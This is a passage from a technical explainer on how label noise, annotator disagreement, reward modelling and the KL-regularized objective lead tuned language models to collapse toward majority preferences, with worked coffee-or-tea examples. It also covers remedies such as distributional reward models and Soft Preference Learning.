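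The proofs also assume that the flip rate is the same for every pair, though they allow errors to be more common in one direction. If labelers err 10% of the time when the first answer is better and 30% when the second is, and developers randomize the order, the effect is the same as a 20% flip rate. But randomizing the order can't cancel labelers' preference for one model's style, because the style stays with the answer in either position.

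Nishimori and colleagues note that labelers are more likely to mislabel similar answers, so flip rates vary between pairs. While a pair's flip rate stays below one half, the reward model still scores the majority's choice higher, but the reward gaps on different pairs are no longer comparable. For example, a 90/10 split with 40% flips gives a fitted gap of 0.32, while a 70/30 split with 5% flips gives 0.75. If most labelers miss a subtle mistake in an answer, the flip rate for that pair exceeds one half, and more labels make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

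*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate flip rate for each example. Noisy labels alone generally can't identify these rates, so the method also needs a small set of labels known to be clean, for instance from an expert audit. The correction therefore depends heavily on which labels count as clean. One of the paper's illustrations compares an answer offering practical help with one offering empathy, both of them appropriate. The paper treats the practical answer as the true preference and labelers who value emotional support as a source of noise. Correcting the labels this way would restore a large reward gap between the two answers, even though people differ in which one they want.

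### When each pair has a single label

Conflicting labels shrink the learned reward gap only when they fall on the same pair or on pairs that the model treats alike. When an isolated pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens toward the answer the label favors, whichever answer that is. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.007 at a gap of 5.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The first should beat the third 73% of the time. Minimizing the loss on that single label makes the learned reward gap between them infinite, and with probability 0.27 the gap favors the third answer. The paper also restates the standard result that the estimates converge to the true rewards as labels accumulate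 on a fixed set of comparisons. The problem arises when comparisons have few labels, and for a language model almost every pair of answers is new.

A dataset might contain 100 differently worded requests for a drink, each with one label, 70 for coffee and 30 for tea. If the reward model treats the requests alike, the opposing labels limit the gap it learns to 0.85 in favor of coffee. If it memorizes each request separately, it learns a large gap for coffee on 70 of them and a large gap for tea on the other 30. The disagreement then appears only as confident, conflicting predictions on requests that should get the same prediction. Memorizing a mistaken label likewise produces a confident error, because the gap no longer shrinks to reflect doubt about the label.

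Developers limit memorization mainly by stopping early. Zhu and colleagues cite OpenAI's observation that a reward model's loss on new data can worsen after one epoch (one pass over the training data). *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, mentions a "catastrophic collapse in performance" during a second epoch. Cohere therefore trained for one epoch, and it set target probabilities below 1. Its most reliable labels had a target of 0.999, so the loss was lowest at a reward gap of 6.9, and reliable ties had a target of 0.5. Zhu and colleagues instead move the labels toward the model's own predictions during training. Pairs compared many times still reach the right gap, while a pair compared only once has little influence.

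Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured which pairs a reward model memorizes. They trained the same model on 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset, leaving each pair out of five of them. For each pair, they compared the average probability the model gave to the preferred answer when the pair was in the training data and when it was not. They did this for PRISM, which has about 58,000 pairs, and for a second dataset of 137,000.

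Most pairs were easy to predict even when the model hadn't trained on them, so heavy memorization was rare. Memorization was greatest on pairs where people had strongly preferred one answer. As preferences got stronger, the model became more confident on pairs it had trained on, but hardly more confident on unseen ones. In PRISM this may be partly because the training loss used people's scores, but the same pattern appeared in the second dataset, where the loss didn't use them.

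The researchers regard this as a misallocation, because memorizing a contested pair could help, whereas the model ought to get an obvious one right without memorizing it. The models also relied on shortcuts. In PRISM, the best predictor of their behavior was which of 21 language models had written each answer. A large reward gap on an unseen pair may therefore reflect a familiar writing style more than agreement among labelers.

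### What trained reward models do with divided votes

Zhang and colleagues, whose taxonomy of disagreements covered MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also tested whether reward models trained on these datasets can distinguish pairs that divided labelers from pairs on which labelers agreed. Both datasets have several labels per pair, which makes shrinkage most likely to appear. The researchers trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two ways, using either a single majority label for each pair or every labeler's judgement as a separate training example. They then measured how much probability the models gave to whichever answer they favored on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

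| New MultiPref pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| No labeler rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most labelers called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Labelers' preferences diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Labelers significantly preferred opposite answers | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Training on all the labels made the models less confident, as the shrinkage formula predicts. A probability of 0.79 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.3, and 0.67 to a gap of 0.7. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) likewise found smaller gaps when reward models trained on vote shares instead of majority votes.

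But Zhang and colleagues found that reward models were about as confident on pairs where labelers disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, and slightly more confident where labelers had strong preferences in opposite directions. This contradicts the formula, which also predicts that gaps should shrink most where labelers disagree. Larger reward models from other developers behaved similarly. One with 27 billion parameters gave its favored answer a probability of 0.76 even on pairs that most labelers had called a tie.

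The researchers also used a small gap to detect divided votes. They scored this detector by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and training on all labels made little difference.

Some of the weakness comes from the test. With only four labels per MultiPref pair, some evenly divided pairs will land in the "agreed" group by chance, which pulls any detector's score toward 0.5. But other kinds of reward model did better on the same pairs, so the test can't be the whole explanation. A more likely reason is that the Bradley–Terry models learned general features that labelers tend to like, such as detail, and gave large gaps to pairs that differ in those features. In the extra labels,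 such features won less reliably than the majority votes had suggested, so every gap shrank. The models still did not learn to recognize the prompts on which people disagree about how much detail they want.

On MultiPref, the model trained on all labels matched individual labelers' choices 65% of the time, close to its typical confidence. The model trained on majority labels matched them about as often, 66% of the time, but was much more confident. Training on all the labels seems to have improved calibration on average without helping the model identify which comparisons labelers disagree on. In this respect it resembles the model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time.

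Recalibrating a finished reward model has the same limitation. To correct possible overconfidence in public reward models, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sorts pairs into bins by predicted probability and replaces each prediction with the observed preference rate in its bin. Every pair in a bin gets the same probability, so the correction can't distinguish a pair that annotators disagree on from one they agree on if the two have similar reward gaps.

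### Hidden context and the Borda count

The choice of labelers and comparisons can distort a reward even when no labeler makes a mistake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but that the reward model can't see, such as the labeler's identity or instructions. In their example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but harms poorer students a great deal.

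For example, suppose that mentioning the grant makes a response 1 point less useful to 80% of users and 10 points more useful to the other 20%. On average, users gain 1.2 points. But the labels split 80/20 against mentioning it, so the reward model learns to score a response 1.39 lower if it mentions the grant, as it would if everyone had the same amount at stake.

With more than two answers, the learned reward does not always follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry rewards rank answers by Borda count, given unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to appear. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a labeler prefers it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. Rewards follow this ranking because, where the loss is lowest, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its observed one, and an answer with a higher reward always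 has a higher average predicted win rate.

Add water to the drink question, and suppose that 55 labelers rank the answers coffee, tea, water, while 45 rank them tea, water, coffee. Coffee beats each alternative by 55 votes to 45. Tea loses to coffee but beats water unanimously:

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count | Fitted reward (coffee set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 45% against coffee, 100% against water | 0.725 | 0.53 |
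| Coffee | 55% against tea, 55% against water | 0.55 | 0 |
| Water | 45% against coffee, 0% against tea | 0.225 | −0.99 |

The reward model ranks tea first and predicts that 63% of people prefer it to coffee, but 55% prefer coffee. No label is wrong, and more data wouldn't help. It's debatable whether ranking tea first is bad, since tea is nobody's last choice and coffee is the last choice of 45 people. But the comparisons with water have changed the reward gap between tea and coffee, so it no longer equals the log-odds of the vote between them.

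Uniform flips move every answer's average win rate toward one half by the same factor, so the ranking by Borda count stays the same while ε is below one half. A related theorem covers noisy judgements more generally. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the usefulness of every answer, the rewards rank answers by their average usefulness, under mild conditions on the noise. Ordinary mistakes in judgement might meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example does not, because users differ far more about the grant than about other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average usefulness from comparisons alone.

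*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relays an objection to the comparison with voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce endless answers and changes as developers collect more labels. The theorem assumes a finite list with even coverage, so it can't predict in detail the ranking a real dataset will produce. But the objection makes the choice of comparisons more important. If nobody had compared anything with water, labels from the same 100 people would have put coffee 0.20 above tea.

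### Reward models that predict a spread

A reward model with a single number for each answer has no separate place to record that people disagree about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues had their models predict a distribution of rewards instead. In one version, each answer has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that a labeler prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

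where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A close vote can now come from similar means or from a wide spread. Unlike the uncertainty that comes from having too few labels, this spread need not vanish as data accumulates.

The researchers tested the idea on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some labelers chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The models had no information about which instruction each labeler had followed. The share of the variation in reward that the text of the answers explains (r²) was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The conflict between the two sets of instructions therefore increased the share of the variation that the text did not explain.

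They then compared safe and harmful answers to prompts written to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that could represent any shape of distribution did so 32.1% of the time when answers were scored by their means. Scoring each answer by the lowest 1% of its distribution, which uses the spread to penalize contested answers, reduced the figure to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

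Zhang and colleagues tested the normal version on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and developed two alternatives that use more of the labelers' data. Like the normal version, the first predicts a mean and spread for each answer, but it also learns from ties and from whether a preference was slight or significant. The second predicts what share of labelers will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. Accuracy below is the share of individual labelers' choices that a model predicted correctly, and AUROC again measures how well it identifies diverging pairs.

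| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, from choices only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, from preference strength | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Shares of scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

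The model trained only on choices was much less accurate than the others. This may be partly because doubling both the means and the spreads in the formula leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so choices alone give little information about how wide a spread is. Records of preference strength help to determine the scale.

The best detector still ranks a diverging pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about 35% of the time. A normal distribution also has a single peak, so it poorly describes two groups with opposite tastes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model whose distributions can have several peaks, and finds that multiple peaks are more common on examples where labelers disagree strongly.

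A developer who has such a distribution must still reduce it to a single score, because the standard policy objective takes one number for each answer. Using the mean discards the spread. Using a low percentile favors answers that few people strongly dislike, which could make a model more cautious about both coffee and tea but would not make it offer each in proportion to its share of the vote.

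## How a small preference becomes a near-certain output

Suppose a reward model has learned the drink vote perfectly, so it scores coffee 0.85 higher than tea, the log-odds of a 70/30 split. A policy that initially suggests the two equally often will, after training on that reward with typical settings, suggest coffee about 9,998 times in 10,000. This happens even when training works as intended, because it follows from the standard objective, which is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

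### The best policy under the standard objective

For any reward, a single policy maximizes the objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *Z(x)* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer starts from its reference probability, and the formula multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this result. Xiao and colleagues prove it by rewriting the objective as

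$$\beta \ln Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

For two answers, *Z* cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. If the reward gap equals the log-odds of the vote, the ratio is

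$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an equivalent form of this result, in which the policy's odds equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by the labelers' odds raised to the power 1/β. The paper reports that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is usually between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the best policy gives the majority's answer if the reference policy gives both answers equally often.

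| Labelers' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98.3% | Over 99.9999% |
| 70/30 | 70% | 99.98% | Over 99.9999% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

These figures assume that the reward is on the log-odds scale, and a developer who rescales rewards before training changes the exponent too.

The penalty is too weak to keep the policy near 70/30. If tea's reward is 0 and coffee's is 0.85, going from an even split to always suggesting coffee raises the expected reward from 0.42 to 0.85, while the penalty can't exceed β ln 2, which is 0.07 at β = 0.1. Stopping at 70% coffee would reduce the penalty by 0.06 but the expected reward by 0.25.

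DPO has the same optimum. With 70 labels for coffee and 30 for tea, its loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, and the margin is β times the change in the policy's log-odds. At β = 0.1, the log-odds must move by 8.5, which takes a policy that started at 50% coffee to 99.98%. Someone could still recover the 70% figure by comparing the tuned model with its reference, but not by reading the answers alone.

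When there are more than two answers, the same exponent applies to each answer's share of first choices, provided the votes fit the extension of the Bradley–Terry model to that case. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With a reference policy that gives each answer equal probability and a β of 0.1, the best policy gives the minimum wage answer 99.996% of the time.

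Real training can stop well short of this optimum. The last section also showed that learned reward gaps often don't match the vote, but that mismatch does little to prevent near-certain outputs. On MultiPref pairs where labelers diverged, reward models trained on every labeler's judgement typically gave their favored answer a probability of 0.66. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would choose the favored answer over the other 99.9% of the time.

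### How much label noise it takes to change the output

Noise that comes from near-ties does make the policy less decisive. With a labeler temperature of γ, the reward model learns the true gap divided by γ, and the policy then divides it again by β:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}+\frac{r_A-r_B}{\gamma\beta}$$

Only the product of the labelers' temperature γ and the penalty β matters, so doubling γ has the same effect as doubling β. If labelers would split 80/20 on a pair at γ = 1, they split 67/33 at γ = 2, and a policy with β = 0.1 then gives the majority's answer 99.9% of the time. The policy does the same if γ stays at 1 and β rises to 0.2. Someone who sees only the finished policy therefore can't tell noisy labelers from a strong penalty. To cancel the exponent of 10 that comes from β = 0.1, labelers would need a temperature of 10,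 at which they would split about 53/47 on the same pair.

Random label flips limit the policy's odds of choosing the preferred answer, but the limit is high. Suppose everyone prefers coffee and 25% of labels are flipped at random. The recorded votes then favor coffee 3 to 1. At β = 0.1 the policy raises those odds to the tenth power, which makes them 59,049 to 1, so it suggests coffee 99.998% of the time. That share falls to 98.3% at a flip rate of 40%, and to 88% at 45%, where labels are barely better than coin tosses.

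The formula implies that a trained policy rarely preserves ordinary disagreement. With β = 0.1 and a 50/50 reference, the policy suggests coffee 70% of the time only if the recorded vote is about 52/48.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when a tuned model virtually ignores the minority's preference. They trace it to two features of the objective, the exponent and the reference policy. The reference policy can distort the split even when the exponent is 1.

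At β = 1, the tuned policy's odds are the reference policy's odds times the labelers' odds. If coffee has a 10% probability under the reference policy, its odds are 1 to 9, and a 70/30 vote for coffee raises them to about 1 to 4. Coffee's probability under the tuned policy is then 21%, although most labelers preferred it. An answer with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever the vote. Replacing the KL divergence with other standard measures of distance from the reference policy doesn't remove this bias, because the reference probabilities remain in the solution.

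Preference matching is the property that a policy gives each answer in proportion to the preference for it:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}}$$

With two answers this is just the Bradley–Terry probability, so a 70/30 vote produces coffee 70% of the time. Xiao and colleagues looked for a term *R*(π) that would make this policy optimal when added to the reward. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must not change the objective, so the quantity

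$$r_i + \frac{d}{d\pi_i}\big(\pi_i R(\pi_i)\big)$$

has to be the same for every answer. In a matching policy, $r_i$ equals $\ln \pi_i$ plus a constant. The derivative of π*R*(π) must therefore be −ln π plus a constant, and integrating gives

$$R(\pi) = -\ln\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so only −ln π affects which policy is best. The average of −ln π over the policy's answers is the output entropy, measured with natural logarithms. So maximizing expected reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy, restores the split. In the drink example, the total is 1.12 at an even split, 1.20 at 70/30 and 0.85 if the policy always suggests coffee.

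A KL penalty with β = 1 has the same effect if the reference policy is uniform over all answers, but no language model is. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from their reference models, one answer was often overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward models' preferences on the same pairs were much more spread out. They suspect length is the cause. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability of about one half, an answer ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely. Because these probabilities are for exact wordings rather than meanings, they overstate the imbalance when the disagreement is about content.

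Removing the reference policy altogether makes the text hard to read. Nearly all sequences of the 50,272 tokens in OPT-1.3B's vocabulary are nonsense, and the reward model has never learned to score nonsense properly. When trained with reward plus entropy, OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard objective. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is, and high values usually mean unnatural text. In one sample answer, Llama-2-7B repeated the word "thank" for most of a page. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only to text to which the reference policy assigns a high enough probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

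Xiao and colleagues tested this version by comparing each tuned model's relative probabilities for pairs of answers with the reward model's. The average KL divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Even after this drop, the Llama model's divergence was as large as that of a model that always chooses an answer to which the reward model gives a 21% chance. The measured entropy of the outputs also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama-2-7B, and the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254. They suggest that the threshold steered the model toward a narrower set of likely texts. The Llama comparison uses β = 1, and its standard model had barely moved from the reference policy, so the experiment is better evidence about the bias from the reference than about the exponent of 10 or 100 in common use.

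### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues kept the reference policy but separated its two roles. The KL penalty is the difference between two quantities, the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy produces text that the reference policy finds unlikely, and the policy's own entropy. The standard objective gives both the same weight β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, written λ here:

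$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big(r(x,y)\big)+\lambda H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *H*(π) is the entropy and *H*(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy. The best policy's odds become

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\lambda}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Setting λ equal to β recovers the standard objective. Setting λ to 1 keeps the labelers' odds unchanged, and a small β then limits the influence of the reference policy. The next table shows how often a model trained with each objective chooses coffee when labelers favor it 70/30.

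| Objective | Reference suggests coffee 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.998% |
| Standard, β = 1 | 21% | 70% | 95% |
| Reward plus entropy, no reference term | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Soft Preference Learning, λ = 1 and β = 0.1 | 65% | 70% | 74% |

The method takes the policy that DPO would produce, raises the probability of every complete answer to the power β/λ, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Slocum and colleagues call λ/β a global temperature, by analogy with the ordinary sampling temperature that users can adjust. A global temperature keeps whole answers in the same order of likelihood. Raising the ordinary temperature instead flattens the probabilities one token at a time, and small errors add up over a long answer. If the chance of a nonsensical token rises from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of getting through 200 tokens without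 one drops from 82% to 13%.

To test Soft Preference Learning, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the HH-RLHF preference data with β = 0.1 and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 new prompts. They scored the answers on three measures of diversity and three of quality, then plotted each diversity measure against each quality measure. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine plots, and beat three refinements of ordinary sampling in six. In short stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising the ordinary temperature to 1.4 produced new names but also strings of gibberish. Soft Preference Learning with a global temperature of 2 varied both the names and the relatives, and the prose remained mostly coherent.

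Diversity also helped with hard mathematics when the model had many attempts. On the hardest group of grade-school problems, DPO found the right answer within 128 attempts 49% of the time, while Soft Preference Learning did so 58% of the time. DPO was slightly ahead with a single attempt, and on medium problems it stayed ahead even at 128 attempts. The best-performing global temperature was only 1.1, which lowers the exponent from 10 to about 9. A 60/40 preference split would still give the majority's choice a probability of 97.6%, so this gain has little to do with representing minority preferences.

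Proportional outputs would require a global temperature of 10 when β is 0.1. Slocum and colleagues tried values up to 11 and found that quality declined well before 10, so they recommend a setting between the standard one and full proportionality. Models trained this way were also better calibrated on multiple-choice tests. The experiments show that the method adds variety, but none checked whether a pair that divided labelers 70/30 came out 70/30 in the model's answers, so only theory supports the claim that outputs match the labelers' split.

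### Sharpening as a majority vote

An exponent above 1 is useful when the minority votes are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues raise this point against their own method, noting that labelers disagree 37% of the time on HH-RLHF, the dataset they trained on, and that much of this disagreement may be random error. If all of it were, each labeler would be picking the wrong answer about 25% of the time. A model that reproduced the votes in proportion would then also be wrong a quarter of the time, even though every labeler knew the right answer. The standard objective with β = 0.1 would give the right answer 99.998% of the time, much as a majority vote among many labelers would.

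But the minority may have settled tastes, in which case the exponent wipes out a real preference just as thoroughly. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that uses a model to choose between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. It matters to the chain whether customers split 90/10 or 60/40, but a model that names the favorite every time doesn't show the difference. Saravanan and colleagues proved that a developer can't tell from ordinary votes which kind of minority they are dealing with.

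Sharpening removes errors only if the recorded majority is right. If 51% of people prefer coffee and a developer asks 100 people at random, tea will get more votes about 38% of the time.

Much of the dispute over preference matching goes away once the type of question is specified. Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion. But developers set one β for the whole training run, so a value that suits arithmetic also applies to questions about drinks and income inequality.

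### Why near-ties do not lead to random answers

If labelers split exactly evenly between coffee and tea, the reward gap is 0 and the policy keeps the reference policy's odds, so it varies its answers only as much as the reference policy does. Independent labeling errors don't change this when there are enough labels, because errors toward coffee and errors toward tea cancel out.

Exact ties are rare, however, and training amplifies small majorities. When the majority exceeds one half by a small amount δ, the log-odds of the vote are about 4δ, and the policy's log-odds shift by about 4δ/β. At β = 0.01, a 51% majority shifts them by about 4, which moves a policy evenly split between the two responses to 98% for the majority's choice.

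With few labels, chance alone can create a small preference. If 100 labelers choose between two answers by tossing coins, the split will typically be about five votes away from 50/50. At β = 0.1, a policy trained on a 55/45 split gives the winning answer 88% of the time. Training turns the random result into a fixed reward that affects every later sample. Which answer benefits is random, so across many prompts these errors have no consistent direction.

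A bias that labelers share favors the same kind of answer on prompt after prompt, so the policy amplifies it like any other preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured several such biases in 2,500 examples from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind many open reward models. When only one of two answers used lists or similar structure, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. If a reward model learned exactly these rates and the answers were otherwise equal, a policy with β = 0.1 and a reference model that produced both answers equally often would give the structured answer 99.8% of the time and the answer with jargon 85% of the time.

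Structured answers may also be better in other ways, so these rates don't isolate the effect of structure. To isolate it, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate only one feature, and collected three human judgements for each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models trained on Skywork scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people largely agreed. But on jargon and vagueness, the models contradicted the human majority more than half the time. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and clearly positive for the reward models (0.36). The reward model can therefore amplify a slight preference in the labels, and the policy can amplify it again.

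Further training on examples in which the exaggerated answer loses cut the reward models' average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement rose slightly for structure, where the models had already been close to human preferences.

### The pull toward typical text

The lean that best explains repetitive answers is a taste for the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias. (They are a different team from the one that classified disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.) Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. The paper models the reward as

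$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+b\,\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real usefulness of the answer, *b* is the strength of the bias, and ε(*x*) is a noise term that is the same for all answers to a prompt and so has no effect on comparisons. The reference policy's log-probability serves as a measure of how typical a text is.

To estimate *b*, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer with equal correctness scores and found that people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. Read as log-odds, 0.57 means that if one answer's words are on average twice as predictable as the other's, about 60% of people prefer the more predictable answer. Some of this preference could be reasonable, since equally correct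 answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is often predictable.

Putting the biased reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+b/\beta}\;e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers the last factor is constant, so the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to the reference policy's probabilities raised to a power above 1. This is pure sharpening, with typicality as the tie-breaker. Likely answers become more likely and unlikely ones less likely. Suppose the reference policy suggests coffee 60% of the time and labelers think both drinks equally good. With *b* = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the tuned model suggests coffee 94% of the time.

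That calculation works for one-token answers. For longer answers, the formula uses the total log-probability, but typicality was measured as the average per token. For a joke of 15 tokens, the measured bias corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4 at β = 0.1, so the bias may account for less of the repetition in longer texts than the formula suggests. A smaller β would strengthen its effect.

However much tuning contributes to repetitive answers, it doesn't seem to erase the alternatives. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, it told the same one each time. When they asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it wrote five different ones. Across poems, stories and jokes, the second kind of prompt made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking directly, and recovered about two thirds of the diversity the model had before tuning.

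Prompts that call for an even choice among several options should be the clearest case of a tie. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls on such prompts. On some, the favored option led by more than 14 in log-odds, or over a million to one. Doubling the sampling temperature would cut a lead of 14 to 7, and the model would still choose the favored option 99.9% of the time over a single alternative. The paper traces the problem to the training stages that teach models to follow instructions, which include more than preference tuning.

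### When tuned models vary too much

Researchers call an overly narrow range of outputs mode collapse, and they disagree about which stage of training causes it. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that imitation of example answers preserved diversity and DPO then reduced it. After tuning, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, received answers that all meant the same thing. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites work by Karouzos and colleagues in which some model families lost most of their diversity during the imitation stage. It also cites an earlier study by Kirk and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning from human feedback narrowed a model's summaries but made no meaningful difference to its diversity when following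 instructions.

Skobelev and colleagues' own experiments show that tuned models can also err in the other direction. They compare how often two answers from a model match with how often two people's answers match:

$$R=\frac{\text{probability that two model answers match}}{\text{probability that two human answers match}}$$

Two people picked at random from the 70/30 drink vote agree 58% of the time. A model that always suggests coffee agrees with itself every time, so its ratio is 1/0.58, or 1.72. A model that tosses a fair coin agrees with itself half the time, so its ratio is 0.5/0.58, or 0.86, which means its answers vary more than people's do.

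They tested four small instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the smaller Qwen model came closest to the human level. On programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of 32 model-written programs per problem with that of programs people had submitted. Both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too diverse, with median ratios ranging from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four models.

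These results mean we can't assume that any tuned model is more uniform than the people it is supposed to represent. They don't refute the formula for the best policy, because the formula describes one stage of training at its optimum, and these models went through several stages that their developers chose for other purposes. Varied programs also don't necessarily reflect varied human preferences, since a weak model may simply try many different things.

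Training directly on people's answers moved the ratio toward 1, whether it had started too high or too low. After about 3,000 survey responses, the median ratio of every model on every survey was within 10% of 1, although smaller amounts of data had raised the smaller Qwen model's ratio to 2.22 on one survey. The difference between the two matching probabilities provably can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that imitates a population closely enough must also vary about as much as the population does. But a model can vary as much as a population without sharing its preferences. If 70% of people choose coffee and 30% choose tea, a model that suggests tea 70% of the time and coffee 30% still has a ratio of exactly 1.

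## Building an assumed noise rate into the loss

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can include an assumed noise rate in the training loss. The effect depends on where the rate appears in the loss. One common method makes the model less decisive than the votes, and another makes it more decisive, even when both assume the same rate.

### Ten percent random answers

Christiano and colleagues made such an assumption in 2017 when they trained reward models on clips of robots and video games. They assumed "a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random". A random choice between two clips still matches the person's preference half the time, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%. The predicted probability becomes

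$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + 0.05$$

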